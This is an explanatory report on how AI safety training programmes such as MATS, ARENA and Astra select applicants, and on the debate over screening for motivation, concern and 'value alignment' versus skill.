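# Selecting for motivation and value alignment in AI safety training programmes

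## How AI safety training programmes choose their participants

AI safety is the field of research and policy work that tries to prevent harm from artificial intelligence. Much of it concerns catastrophic risk, the possibility that advanced AI causes a very large-scale disaster, up to human extinction. According to *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, the number of people working full time on reducing such risks grew from a few dozen in 2017 to over a thousand by 2025.

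Many people enter AI safety through training programmes, which include courses, bootcamps and fellowships. Kairos and Constellation, two organisations that run such programmes, estimated that about 2,000 research fellows would pass through training in 2026. Places are scarce, and the skills the programmes teach are as useful for building more powerful AI as for making it safe. Many programmes therefore try to admit people who want to reduce the risks from AI. It is uncertain whether applications can identify these people, since applicants can claim this motivation without having it.

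### Courses, bootcamps and fellowships

Introductory courses require the least of their participants. BlueDot Impact runs the best-known ones, which teach newcomers and professionals from other fields what the risks are and what people are doing about them. According to 80,000 Hours, BlueDot has seven staff and has reached more than 7,000 people since 2021, nearly 1,000 of whom now work full-time in AI safety.

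Skills bootcamps spend less time on argument and more on writing code. ARENA, a London programme for people who already program well, runs for five weeks, the first of which is optional. Participants work in pairs on the basics of neural networks, then interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), reinforcement learning (training by reward) and the testing of language models, and finish with a project of their own. Participants in summer 2026 guessed they would have needed nearly ten weeks to learn the same material alone.

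Mentored research fellowships are the most sought after. Fellows spend some months on a research project supervised by a senior researcher, called a mentor, and the fellows under one mentor or team form a stream. The largest programme is MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security), which places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each cohort, mostly in Berkeley and London. LASR Labs, also in London, puts people into teams of three or four for 13 weeks, and each team writes an academic paper. Pivotal's summer 2026 fellowship lasted nine weeks and had about 25 fellows. Its fellows have come from philosophy, policy, physics and biology as well as machine learning, according to Ogar (2026) on the listings site Opportunity Desk. AI companies now run fellowships too. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, began with a pilot for 10 to 15 people and has taken more than 200 since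 early 2025.

These places are attractive. MATS offers mentors from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the safety research group Redwood Research, along with a $19,200 stipend for twelve weeks, $24,000 of computing and free housing. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship* in Berkeley pays $8,400 a month for five months. Fellows who do well can often stay on. According to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*, about 80% of those who apply for its funded extension of six to twelve months get it.

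Programmes also offer contacts and a route to jobs. ARENA participants said they learnt most about the wider field over shared lunches and dinners. Over 35% of Anthropic's past fellows went on to join the company. MATS reports that 75% of its pre-2026 alumni now work in AI alignment, transparency and security; Constellation reports over 80% for Astra's first cohort, and LASR Labs reports 90%. These figures are self-reported and include people who would have found such work anyway. The six participants who had a safety job lined up at the end of ARENA's summer 2026 bootcamp had all secured it before the bootcamp began. A place on a programme is also a credential, although MATS (2026) discouraged people who mainly wanted coursework or a credential from applying.

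### Why programmes care about motivation

ARENA teaches skills that are also needed for capabilities work, that is, making AI systems more powerful. Participants build a language model from scratch, train agents by reinforcement learning and implement the method companies use to tune their models on human ratings. Because its curriculum would serve people in either kind of work, ARENA looks first for applicants who will probably go into safety, and only then at their technical ability, above all in Python programming.

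Some participants in Anthropic's fellowships now do capabilities-focused projects, and Anthropic states in its job posting that all applicants use the same portal, though it is working to separate the applications for safety and security. Pay also gives people a reason to choose capabilities work. Anthropic has advertised four-month posts for January 2027 for scientists and other scholars who will help Claude reason about hard problems in their fields. Business Today's *Anthropic opens applications for 2027 STEM & conceptual reasoning fellowships* gives the pay as $100,000 to $167,000, roughly four to six times MATS's weekly rate. The scientists need a PhD and professional experience, so few people could move into such a post straight from a bootcamp, but a researcher some years further into their career could.

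It is unclear how often trainees drift into harmful work. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that people who build up the field may steer others towards work with a negative impact, and says it has seen this happen. It judges such outcomes significantly rarer than good ones but gives no count.

### How competitive entry has become

MATS accepted 33% of its applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025. Applications have risen unevenly. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* reports 1,184 completed applications for the sixth cohort, 878 for the seventh, 1,454 for the eighth, 1,296 for the ninth and 2,210 for the tenth, in summer 2026. MATS made about 120 offers in that last round, or roughly one for every eighteen applicants.

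Other programmes are similarly competitive. ARENA's eighth bootcamp, held in May and June 2026, drew 571 applications, and 27 people started it. The previous bootcamp drew about 370 applications. Pivotal puts its acceptance rate at around 3% and that of similar programmes at 1 to 5%. According to 80,000 Hours, an AI policy fellowship run by the think tank IAPS drew thousands of applications in a single round.

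When so few applicants are accepted, a programme can turn away able people whose interest in safety seems weak. It also has very little time for each applicant. Several programmes have shortened their forms while applicant numbers grew. Pivotal cut its main form to under an hour because applying takes up candidates' time and most of them get nothing for it. MATS cut its form to one or two hours for the round that brought in its largest pool. A short form leaves less room to learn why someone wants to join.

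### One selection process, step by step

Until 2026, the streams at MATS reviewed their own applicants, with some central review in the ninth cohort. MATS moved to centralised review for the tenth cohort, MATS 10.0. MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* describes the procedure in detail.

Applicants first filled in a form about their background, experience and motivation, and chose from five broad research tracks, such as empirical research or technical governance. A large language model screened the forms, removing people who clearly fell below a minimum bar and suggesting streams that might suit each applicant. These suggestions were advisory and inclusive, and streams ranked only about 3% of the applicants recommended to them. The model's recommendations against applicants were more reliable, since streams almost never ranked those applicants.

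In the second stage a language model again did the marking, this time against rubrics, which are written guides to what earns each score. On the empirical track, MATS combined the marks into one composite score:

composite = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

Technical execution was itself a weighted average of machine learning engineering (0.50), software engineering (0.30) and mathematics (0.20), which made up 17.5%, 10.5% and 7% of the whole score respectively. MATS also multiplied the research mark by 1.0 if the applicant's experience was directly relevant to their chosen streams, 0.85 if it was adjacent and 0.60 if it was distant. If two applicants both earned 8 out of 10 for research skills, one in a directly relevant field and one in a distant field, the second applicant's mark would fall to 4.8. This would lower their composite score by 1.6 points,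 more than the whole soft-skills component could contribute.

This score does not include motivation. The closest factor is relevance, which depends on what applicants have worked on, whatever their reasons. An applicant who cares a great deal about catastrophic risk but has so far studied only particle physics gets no credit for caring. In addition to the first-stage form, MATS assessed motivation by scoring each applicant's theory of change, their account of how their work would reduce risk. MATS (2026) recommends keeping that score as a low-effort screen but not trusting it blindly.

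About 600 people advanced. The composite score largely determined who did, with nearly everyone in the top fifth going through and almost nobody in the bottom three fifths. MATS made exceptions for 14 people, who advanced by a special route tied to CodeSignal, an automated coding test. Streams ranked five of them, but none of the 14 lowest scorers among those who had advanced in the ordinary way. The sample is tiny, but the difference suggests that the cut-off excluded some people whom mentors would have wanted.

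In the third stage the remaining applicants applied to particular streams. Each stream ranked its own candidates, and MATS used these lists to make about 120 offers and put about 63 more people on a waiting list. Interpretability streams favoured mathematics and relevant research skill, while streams working on the control and oversight of AI systems favoured software engineering and soft skills. The stream descriptions for the following round, in MATS's *Autumn 2026*, also ask for different things. The Alignment Research Center, a small theoretical group in Berkeley, asks for a strong background in mathematics, and a stream on physical defences against engineered pathogens wants people who will try many angles on a problem and contact companies or build prototypes themselves. Any weight given to motivation among the final 600 therefore came from the judgment of individual mentors.

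MATS has since changed the details. Applicants for the round that starts in January 2027 wrote two long answers of about 200 to 600 words each and sat a 20-minute test of numerical, probabilistic and spatial reasoning. Those who advanced on the empirical track then took one or two standardised assessments of technical skill and "research taste", the ability to tell which questions are worth pursuing. Mentors could add interviews and work tests before ranking their candidates. Applicants also rank the streams, and a matching procedure uses both sets of rankings to give each successful applicant a single offer. MATS bars applicants from using language models to write any part of the application unless a particular test allows it.

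### What different programmes look for

MATS's advice to applicants puts much more emphasis on motivation than its composite score does. It says that the programme is for people dedicated to making AI safe and well governed, and that wanting "a general career in AI" is not enough. It also lists "mission alignment" among the qualities that mentors look for. Other programmes' public criteria vary in how much they emphasise motivation. The table includes the OpenAI Safety Fellowship, a paid programme for outside researchers. Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* (2026) gives the fellowship's terms.

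| Programme | Stated criteria | How it chooses |
|---|---|---|
| MATS | Commitment to AI safety, research or technical record, credible references (MATS's advice to applicants) | Form, reasoning test, assessments on the empirical track, mentor ranking |
| Astra | Constellation lists motivation to reduce catastrophic risk first, then relevant experience and the wish for a full-time safety role or a new safety organisation | Screening, mentor's own tests and reference check, interview (strategy stream) |
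| ARENA | ARENA lists the likelihood of pursuing safety over general AI development first, then technical aptitude | Form, coding test, interviews |
| Pivotal | Motivation and ability matter more than background, in Ogar's listing | Form, video interview, work task for the mentor, personal interview |
| LASR Labs | LASR Labs lists technical, research and communication skills | Skills assessment, interview |
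| Anthropic Fellows | Anthropic cares more about the ability to carry out research than about credentials | Application and interviews, which Constellation manages |
| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | Research ability, technical judgment and execution, according to Help Net Security | Application with letters of reference |

LASR Labs is unusual because none of its listed criteria is about wanting to reduce existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster), even though that is the purpose of the programme and all its projects. The closest criterion is the ability to develop a theory of change for a project, which it lists under research ability. Somebody could do that well as an intellectual exercise and then take a job in capabilities work. LASR Labs may reasonably expect its subject matter to put off people with no interest in safety, and it describes itself as a good fit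 for those who want to join a technical safety team within a year.

For the strategy and governance stream of its Astra Fellowship, where fellows study which problems matter and what to do about them, Constellation selects for commitment more than most programmes do. According to the general Astra page, applicants need no earlier experience in AI safety. For this stream, however, Constellation wants people who put a career in AI safety first, and it requires them to have already engaged with the subject. The application takes about 30 minutes and doesn't ask applicants to write at length about their motivation. *Astra Fellowship Strategy and Governance Stream* lists a CV, at least two references and, as a strong recommendation, writing samples. The evidence of commitment therefore has to come from what applicants have already done and from people who know them.

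Applicants' previous experience often comes from another programme. Constellation names MATS alumni among the junior applicants it hopes to attract, and cites fellowships such as ERA and Pivotal as the kind of exposure it wants mid-career applicants to have. MATS points prospective applicants to SPAR for research experience, ARENA's curriculum for engineering skills and BlueDot's courses for the basics. One programme's early decision about who seems committed can therefore become part of the evidence that the next programme uses.

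## What motivation and value alignment mean in selection

Programmes say they want commitment, mission alignment or motivation to reduce catastrophic risk. These terms can mean several things, and people arguing about a programme's intake often mean different ones without noticing.

In one dispute about MATS, a critic complained about how few participants could explain existential risk from AI, and the reply was mostly about how worried they were. It took place on the forum LessWrong, in the discussion under *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025) by Ryan Kidd, who co-leads MATS. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind LessWrong, wrote that half of the people finishing a MATS cohort couldn't really say why AI might be an existential risk. Someone who had attended the fourth and eighth cohorts thought this was partly true, but also thought that most of the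 eighth cohort were very concerned about existential risk. This person cited a poll in which a significant minority seemed to have pre-ordered a new book on it by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known people to warn of extinction from AI. Both commenters could be right, since people can worry a great deal about a danger they can't explain.

### Five things that programmes run together

Understanding means being able to explain the arguments for catastrophic risk, such as why an AI system that learns from rewards might seek power, or why people might get only one chance to make a very capable system safe. A bright student could learn to do this in a few weeks without agreeing with any of the arguments.

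Belief means thinking the arguments are right, or likely enough to be right that they matter. The founders of Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate work, know the arguments and reject them. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) wrote that they wanted to engage with critics who think their work will destroy the world, but that these critics have no standard argument or single text to respond to.

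Concern means caring whether an AI catastrophe happens. Someone might put the chance at one in ten and still regard it as other people's problem, much as many people accept the science of climate change but rarely think about it.

Commitment is the readiness to act on that concern even when another job offers more money, more status or more interesting problems. It's a disposition, so it may never show in somebody who never gets a better offer.

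Shared outlook is agreement with the wider views of a programme or the community around it. These include views about which research directions are promising and whether it's acceptable to work for an AI company, and sometimes moral and political views that have little to do with AI.

Motivation covers concern, commitment and anything else that moves a person to do the work, such as curiosity or ambition. Value alignment, in the sense of agreement between a person's goals and an organisation's, is closest to concern. People also use the term to mean a shared outlook, which causes much of the trouble described below.

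The five are connected. It's hard to be concerned about a risk without believing in it at least a little. Some people in the field also argue that anyone who really understood the case for catastrophe would be much less likely to take a job in capabilities work. If so, a test of understanding would indirectly test the rest. That may be true on average, but Mechanize's founders are a clear exception.

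### What each screening question touches

Most of the questions that programmes ask bear directly on only one or two of the five.

| What the applicant has to do | What a good answer shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Explain why advanced AI might cause a catastrophe | Understanding | Whether the applicant believes the explanation |
| Estimate how likely a catastrophe is | Stated belief | Whether the applicant minds |
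| Give a theory of change | Understanding, and some skill at planning | Whether the applicant wants the change |
| Say why they want to join | Stated concern | Whether the concern would survive a better offer |
| Describe their career plans | Present intentions | Commitment, when the plans become costly |
| Discuss the safety literature they have read | Understanding and interest | Whether concern, curiosity or ambition led them to read it |
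| List community courses, events and groups | Contact with people who share the outlook | Concern and commitment |

Real criteria often combine several of these. According to MATS's *Lee Sharkey*, Sharkey, who leads interpretability research at the company Goodfire, asks how deeply candidates for his MATS stream have engaged with the relevant safety literature and whether their research interests fit "a well developed theory of impact". A candidate who does well on this has read widely and thought carefully, but the criterion would not distinguish someone worried about AI from an equally thorough candidate who simply finds the subject interesting. Sharkey may not need it to, because he is choosing people to do research with him and also lists scientific, mathematical and engineering ability and conscientiousness.

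The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) has asked job applicants a multiple-choice question about how far they take part in the effective altruism movement. AK. and West (2022) examined the answers in *Does participation in Effective Altruism predict success when applying to CEA?* Attending a conference or reading a book is easy to record, but people go to conferences for many reasons, and someone who has never heard of the movement can care deeply about the problems it works on.

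None of the questions in the table measures commitment directly. The question about career plans comes closest, but an applicant can sincerely intend to stay in safety work and still have no idea how they would respond to an offer of several times the salary.

### An engineer who doesn't care

Many mentors would be glad to have an engineer who builds excellent tools for safety researchers but is indifferent to catastrophic risk. Neel Nanda leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind and has mentored about 50 junior researchers. *Neel Nanda MATS applications open due Aug 29*, his post for the round that closed in August 2025, lists clear writing, good taste in problems, technical skill, truth-seeking, scepticism and pragmatism among the qualities he values, but not concern about AI risk. Arthur Conmy, a former MATS scholar who works for Nanda, says in MATS's *Arthur Conmy* that "it helps"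 to be motivated to use interpretability for AI safety, but he puts more stress on working fast and choosing sensible next steps.

The argument for taking the engineer is that good tools work whatever their maker thinks about extinction. People also do careful work out of professional pride or curiosity, so indifference to risk doesn't mean someone cares only about money. The argument against is that people can usually satisfy their pride and curiosity more easily by building more powerful AI, where the problems are just as absorbing and the resources are far greater.

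A calculation in *Altruistic organizations should consider counterfactuals* makes the case for the engineer stronger than it first looks. If an altruistic candidate would do X amount of good in a job, and Y amount of good elsewhere without it, then hiring them adds only

Z = X − Y

If the altruist would do 10 units of good in the job and 7 elsewhere, hiring them adds 3. An indifferent engineer who would do 5 in the job and none elsewhere adds 5, and so is the better hire despite being half as good at the job. According to the essay, this is unlikely to change many hiring decisions, since the candidate who is better at the job is usually still the better hire.

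A training programme also has to count what the person does afterwards, because they leave after a few months with better skills and a better CV. If the engineer then moves to capabilities work and does 4 units of harm that would not otherwise have happened, the programme's gain falls from 5 to 1, and the altruist is the better choice again. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why a mentor and a programme can reasonably disagree about the same applicant. The mentor mostly sees the months of the project, whereas the programme is also responsible for what it has prepared the person to do next. An organisation that hired the engineer permanently could keep them on useful work, so it would have much less reason to care what they believed.

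### A candidate who explains everything and wants a laboratory job

The next applicant clearly explains every argument for catastrophic risk and says, perhaps only to friends, that their aim is a job at a leading AI laboratory. This applicant would score near the top on tests of understanding, and one of Mechanize's founders would also score highly.

Wanting a laboratory job is weaker evidence against the candidate than it seems. The laboratories employ many safety researchers, and Nanda counts it as a success of his stream that seven of his former scholars now do interpretability research at leading AI companies. To learn anything from this wish, the programme would need to know which job the candidate wants and what they would do if the only offer came from a capabilities team. An interviewer can ask about the candidate's plans, but the response to a capabilities offer depends on commitment,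 and the candidate may not know how they would respond.

### A worried candidate who joins a frontier company

Some people understand the arguments, believe them, care about the outcome, and conclude that the best response is to join a company building the most advanced AI. They may think that careful people should be present when these companies make important decisions, or that the safest developer should also be the strongest. Such candidates meet all the listed criteria, except that some programmes would say they lack the shared outlook.

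The field has had many such people. When Kidd asked for more founders, Habryka replied that the central examples of founders in AI safety were surely the people who started Anthropic and OpenAI, and arguably DeepMind. Another contributor to the discussion thought that most of the talent in AI safety already works at the big laboratories, and that social prestige in the San Francisco Bay Area also draws people to them. An observer can therefore learn very little about people's motivation from their decision to join one of these companies, because concern about AI, status and pay are all reasons to join.

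One case from the same discussion is similarly ambiguous. Between 2018 and 2020 a contributor helped the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an early AI safety organisation, to recruit people at workshops. Their clearest effect was on a participant who at first seemed uninterested in AI safety and by the end had decided to work on it. A few months later the participant left a job outside machine learning to do capabilities work at OpenAI, and was still doing it years afterwards. The participant's concern about safety may have been shallow and given way to a better offer, or the participant may have sincerely thought this was the way to help. The two possibilities look identical from outside, though a programme might want to admit the participant in one case and not the other.

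People also disagree about which work counts as harmful. Richard Ngo, who has worked on alignment at DeepMind and on governance at OpenAI, came to doubt the usual distinction between alignment research and capabilities research. Looking back on an argument about whom the safety community should ostracise, he wrote that both sides should first have asked whether anyone can draw a clear line between the two. Still, he thinks it very plausible that the rest of the effective altruism movement will mainly end up as a recruiting pipeline for Anthropic, and that this would mostly be bad.

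Screening for concern wouldn't exclude this candidate, who has plenty of it. To turn the candidate away, a programme would have to select for agreement with its own view of the companies. That may be legitimate, but it's a strategic judgment on which well-informed people disagree, and applicants should be able to find out that the programme is making it.

### Curiosity as an alternative criterion

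Some researchers mainly want to understand how intelligence works and treat its dangers as secondary. A screen for concern about those dangers would count this against them, but Ngo thinks it should count in favour of technical researchers.

He made the case in the discussion under Kidd's post. He was not convinced that caring about existential risk was a key measure for technical researchers, and was more interested in people who want to understand intelligence very deeply, whether in the abstract or in neural networks. He thought caring about the risk was sometimes a good proxy for this wish, but that people should not conflate the two. He was disappointed with MATS by this standard. At a recent poster session, he thought a large majority of the projects were fairly shallow, though he allowed that three months is very little time for deep work.

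Part of his explanation was that even when mentors want participants to spend their time thinking, participants' careers gain most from projects that other people can easily recognise and judge. As an intern with the researcher Owain Evans in 2017, however, he mostly sat and thought about AI safety for three months and produced some blog posts. He believes this led him to think more deeply afterwards, though he finds it hard to say how much it helped. He therefore chose people for his latest group at MATS who seemed happy to think for the whole programme without feeling much pressure to produce something. He didn't yet know how well this would work.

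The entry for his MATS stream, *Richard Ngo*, fits this view and lists no required qualifications. He looks for "very clear and curious thinking", which applicants can show through, for example, good blog posts, creative projects or something interesting to say about his own work. Projects are also open-ended, provided they aim at a clear conceptual understanding of something interesting. One recent project treated a person's past, present and future selves as players in a game, with partly conflicting interests.

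There is some support for the idea that curiosity makes for better research. Sharkey will not assign projects to his scholars, because in his experience good research depends on intrinsic motivation to pursue a particular direction. He also points out that capable AI systems are extremely interesting to study, apart from any concern for safety. But they are at least as interesting at a company with vastly more computing power, which makes curiosity a weaker basis for choosing people who will stay in safety work.

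Habryka replied that he had been describing the people he would want to hire at Lightcone, and that he did want employees who were on board with the organisation's mission. He expected other mentors to want the same for theirs. He felt much less strongly about this for the field as a whole, and said he could end up quite excited about a programme like MATS that was built around an ambitious attempt to understand intelligence.

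The disagreement is therefore smaller than it first appeared. An organisation with a mission needs staff who will choose the mission when it conflicts with something else they want, particularly where nobody can easily check their work. A research programme might do well to admit some people who can't leave a hard problem alone. A programme like MATS is a difficult case because it both trains researchers and supplies organisations with staff. It can admit some of each, since a stream like Ngo's needs different people from a stream that prepares participants for jobs in safety organisations.

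### How effective altruists use the term

The phrase "value alignment" came into AI safety selection largely from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to help others and has been a major source of the field's money and staff. Employers in the movement have long asked whether candidates are "value-aligned", often without saying what they should be aligned with.

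*Talent value alignment and scaling the animal movement*, by a learning specialist who is helping to build an animal-welfare organisation, gives an unusually explicit definition of value alignment. Value-aligned people try to do the most good with limited resources, take animal suffering seriously, care about evidence and cost-effectiveness, and change their minds when they learn something new. The author admits that this is hard to measure and lists signals that are partial and imperfect: regular volunteering, courses, thoughtful contributions to online debate, membership of local groups, and choices about lifestyle and giving.

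The same author argues that if two candidates are equally capable, employers have no reason to be wary of the aligned one, and that alignment matters most in leadership and in work that managers find hard to monitor. *EA organizations often underrate experience relative to "intelligence" and "value alignment"* argues that many effective altruism organisations have gone too far in prioritising alignment. But one reply warned that hiring people who don't share the values causes a drift that is insignificant at first and significant later.

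Critics say that the term has a second, hidden meaning. ConcernedEAs, a group of effective altruists who wanted reform, argued in *What actually is “value-alignment”?* that people who use the term seldom mean only a dedication to doing the most good. According to the group, they also mean acceptance of a set of views that includes the priority of the very long-term future, usually some form of utilitarianism, a particular style of reasoning about probabilities and a broadly optimistic account of historical progress. Few of these views follow from wanting to do good, so a person could want to do good and still not count as value-aligned.

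One reply to the group proposed a much less demanding definition, under which a person is value-aligned if they would make some personal sacrifice to benefit others and think that helping more is better than helping less. In the reply's own example, a socialist who spends his days sabotaging shipments of foreign aid would qualify, provided he did it because he sincerely thought it the best way to help and would stop if the facts persuaded him otherwise. By the same reasoning, someone who rushed to build powerful AI in the sincere belief that delay leads to deaths would also qualify. This definition is fair to dissenters, but it's of little use for predicting what a programme's graduates will do.

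Sam Bankman-Fried founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and gave heavily to the movement's causes before he was convicted of fraud. Ngo thinks he was plausibly very well aligned with most of the movement's stated principles but did not share the ordinary ethics of society, which the movement mostly took for granted. A programme could make the same mistake if it examined an applicant's views on extinction carefully but never asked a former colleague whether the applicant is honest.

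### The conformity objection

The best-known case against selecting for value alignment is Carla Zoe Cremer's *Objections to value alignment between effective altruists* (2020), which covers effective altruism as a whole and draws on her experience of it between 2015 and 2020. According to Cremer, the term had no clear public definition, although central organisations used it to decide whom to hire, fund and trust. She thought it meant agreeing with enough of the community's accepted values, methods, priorities and even habits of diet and giving to pass an arbitrary threshold. The accepted values included critical thinking, so someone who raised minor criticisms still counted as aligned, but someone who disagreed about the fundamentals might not.

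Cremer argues that people who share assumptions work together quickly because they don't have to debate the basics, so a movement that wants the most benefit from its resources will prefer them. But they are also likely to share blind spots. She distinguishes assumptions that members don't realise they are making from those they know are open to question but have never examined. Neither kind gets examined unless somebody disagrees strongly enough to force an investigation and the group takes that person seriously. Selection for alignment removes the people most likely to disagree in this way. Since nobody knows how to achieve goals as large as the movement's without making mistakes, she thinks the harm of losing the means to notice them outweighs the benefit of the extra speed.

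She also describes how the problem could reinforce itself. Leaders choose applicants and grant recipients who think as they do, and some of those people become leaders. Members admire intelligence, so anyone who questions a leader's decision risks seeming not to understand it. Newcomers who like the same blogs and hobbies feel at home and apply for jobs, while others drift away or never join. Cremer said that people had told her privately that they had the same worries, but kept quiet in public because they feared losing respect or funding.

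She acknowledges that her evidence is weaker than her argument. She notes that 81% of effective altruists surveyed in 2019 favoured consequentialism, the view that only outcomes determine what is right, compared with 23% of philosophers in a separate survey. The gap is striking, but it doesn't show that anyone selected for consequentialism because, as one commenter pointed out, a movement devoted to improving the world as much as possible will naturally attract consequentialists. The rest of her evidence is largely her own observation, and she asked for research into how much agreement is useful.

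The most direct reply to Cremer was that she had overstated the movement's ambition, because its members who worry about the long-term future are mainly trying to prevent extinction, which almost every ethical theory supports. On this view, they resemble an interest group more than a government, and an interest group can reasonably prefer efficiency to diversity. Another commenter thought that a young community should begin with strong agreement and loosen it later, because a vague community can't easily become a focused one. A third said that people who think catastrophe is close may accept being wrong about many things if they can move fast enough to prevent it, whereas those who expect more time should spend some of it checking their assumptions. That commenter favoured more checking.

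The interest-group reply is more convincing about the goal than about the means. Hardly anybody wants human extinction, but people who work full time on preventing it disagree about which research helps, and some think that popular kinds of safety work are useless. One critic, commenting on Kidd's post, accused MATS of dropping nearly all the mentors working on the real problems of alignment in favour of those working on easier problems. Kidd replied that the comment referred to two particular mentors, and that a committee including experts in their field had informed a difficult decision. Such committees are a normal way to judge research, but Cremer's worry would apply to them, since experts who share a view of the field can all miss the same thing.

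Defenders of value alignment claim nearly the opposite of Cremer. *Talent value alignment and scaling the animal movement* argues that people who care deeply about a mission are often more willing to challenge bad decisions, because for them the mission limits what the organisation may do. Both claims can be true if one is about concern for the mission and the other is about a shared outlook. Someone who is very concerned about catastrophic risk has a strong reason to point out that a research programme isn't reducing it, but someone who shares the programme's outlook is less likely to notice. Selecting for concern would then improve a programme's ability to correct itself, while selecting for a shared outlook would damage it.

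Separating the two in an interview is harder. A commenter on Cremer's essay worried that value alignment can become a way for managers to hire people who remind them of themselves, and an interviewer who hears familiar names and phrases may well mistake them for concern. ConcernedEAs wanted employers to judge a candidate's expertise, suitability for the role and agreement with the movement's orthodoxy separately, and to seek out some people with unorthodox views. Separate judgements would also help a training programme, because an interviewer who had to write down which of the five things an answer showed would find it harder to reject a worried, capable applicant for disagreeing about which research matters.

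## The argument that selection is the main way to steer a programme's effects

A programme needs to select for motivation only if it has no better way to influence what people do with their training. In a November 2025 LessWrong discussion about how MATS recruits, one commenter argued that no better way exists, describing MATS as an early-career training programme "with no accountability" and writing that "selecting and cultivating motivation is by far the best steering tool we have". In this view, a programme that ignored motivation should expect people to follow incentives, or else to do things that look almost random to anyone trying to reduce risk.

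### The dispute over MATS participants

The claim came out of a disagreement over whether MATS cohorts were getting better or worse. In a comment on *AI safety undervalues founders*, Habryka wrote that the median participant had become steadily weaker over the last few cohorts. He said recent participants might be better machine learning researchers, but that they contributed less to the field than the early ones and lost interest when he talked about AI strategy.

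Kidd disagreed. From his own experience, he thought it was wrong to say that half of a cohort couldn't explain existential risk, and he argued that quality had risen. The acceptance rate had fallen, while mentors' ratings, job placements and scores on the CodeSignal test had improved. Habryka was unimpressed by the acceptance rate. He worried that a prestigious programme attracts people who are good at looking suitable, and he would expect the rate to fall if more of them applied. He took the mentors' ratings more seriously, but suspected that they had gone up because MATS now had more mentors who wanted only machine learning skill. Kidd said this was basically correct. More and more mentors cared mainly about whether a fellow could do research, which he called "a feature, not a bug".

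The two therefore agreed about what had changed but disagreed about whether it was an improvement. Neither had tested what participants understood. Other commenters suggested explanations that don't involve bad selection. One pointed out that the first cohorts could draw on people who had followed AI safety for years. Most of them had already applied by the time the cohorts grew, so their share was bound to fall. Another guessed that the early participants, whom MATS chose more for their engagement with a niche field, were weaker on average but more varied, and so included more of the people who later mattered most. The commenter called this about 80% armchair reasoning. The participant who attended both the fourth and eighth cohorts gave it slight support, having met more impressive people in the fourth but also more very incompetent ones.

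### Five premises

The commenter who called selection the best steering tool did not spell out the reasoning, but it seems to need five premises:

1. A programme can't control what participants do after they leave.
2. The skills it teaches are as useful for capabilities work as for safety work.
3. Pay, status and interesting problems pull people towards capabilities work.
4. People who want to reduce catastrophic risk resist that pull better than others do.
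5. A programme can identify those people when it admits them.

The argument has five premises and fails if any of them is false. If a programme could control what its alumni did, it wouldn't have to predict their choices. If the skills it taught were useless outside safety, it would have little to fear from its alumni. If nothing pulled people towards capabilities work, most would probably stay in safety. Selecting for motivation wouldn't help if motivated people were drawn away as easily as indifferent ones, or if nobody could recognise motivation in an applicant. Only this last premise depends on data about real applications.

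### What a programme can still control

A programme has almost no control over what fellows do after they leave. The contributor who helped MIRI recruit at workshops said the same was true of recruiting in general, and that recruiters also see little of other people's reasoning or goals.

While people are on the programme, however, it has considerable influence, mainly through its choice of mentors. In an interview on Jacob Haimes's podcast *Into AI Safety*, Kidd described how this choice developed at MATS. For an early cohort, he mostly picked people whose writing had influenced him or who worked in the same offices. When MATS got funding for 60 participants, he began to worry that it could push the field in the wrong direction. For a later summer cohort, about 30 expert advisers reviewed 275 mentor applications. MATS accepted the top 10%, rejected the bottom 40%, and decided on the rest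 based on earlier ratings and which research topics the programme lacked.

These decisions can redirect a whole cohort. One commenter in the November discussion recalled that between a third and a half of the projects in MATS's fifth cohort were in interpretability. The commenter had worried that MATS was sending so many strong engineers into one area when they lacked the skills to judge how useful it was. Their opinion of MATS improved when it moved away from that concentration. MATS could make this change without selecting more committed fellows.

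The choice of mentors has less effect on what fellows do next. They leave with a reference and some experience in their mentor's area, which makes a similar job easier to get, but they can still join a capabilities team. The first premise therefore holds best for short courses and bootcamps, which have no mentors to choose and can't extend anyone's stay, and less well for a fellowship that can support people for up to another year. A programme like MATS may well have more influence over which safety research gets done by choosing mentors than by choosing fellows, though its choice of fellows may well matter more for whether they stay in safety.

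### Skills, pay and status

Few people dispute that the skills are useful for both safety and capabilities work, but MATS has given a reason to worry less about this. *How MATS addresses "mass movement building" concerns* (2023) was a reply to critics who thought that programmes were trying to grow the field too quickly. The median MATS participant was then a master's or doctoral student in machine learning, computer science, mathematics or physics, and only 10% were undergraduates. MATS believed that most participants would have ended up working in AI anyway. If so, when a participant goes into capabilities work, the programme's harm is limited to getting them there sooner or better prepared.

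The pull towards capabilities work is strong. Habryka pointed out that machine learning jobs in industry are among the best paid and most prestigious in the world, and he thought this affects the programmes as well as their alumni. The organisations with the most money want people who can run experiments, so a programme that measures its success by job placements will tend to produce those people. The faster growth of AI companies may add to the pressure. Kidd estimated that AI safety research talent was growing by a factor of 1.25 a year, while frontier AI companies had been growing by a factor of two to three. People who finish their training and can't find a safety job can easily find another kind of job.

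Yet few seem to have left for capabilities work. Kidd estimated that about 2% of MATS alumni do such work at frontier companies. That would be about nine people, based on the count of some 446 alumni that the host gave in the introduction to *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a January 2026 episode of The Cognitive Revolution podcast. MATS may have selected people who resist the pull, or the pull may be weaker than it looks, since AI companies also pay well for safety research. The 2% figure is one person's estimate, leaves out capabilities work elsewhere, and depends on where Kidd draws the line between safety and capabilities work.

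### Whether motivated people resist the pull

Commitment resists incentives by definition, but applicants mostly show understanding and stated concern, and there is little evidence that these resist incentives. Someone in the November discussion claimed that people who understand the case for catastrophe tend to avoid capabilities jobs. They thought understanding would make a meaningful difference among the kind of people who get into MATS, though the chance of taking such a job would stay "far from zero". Nobody there had data to test this.

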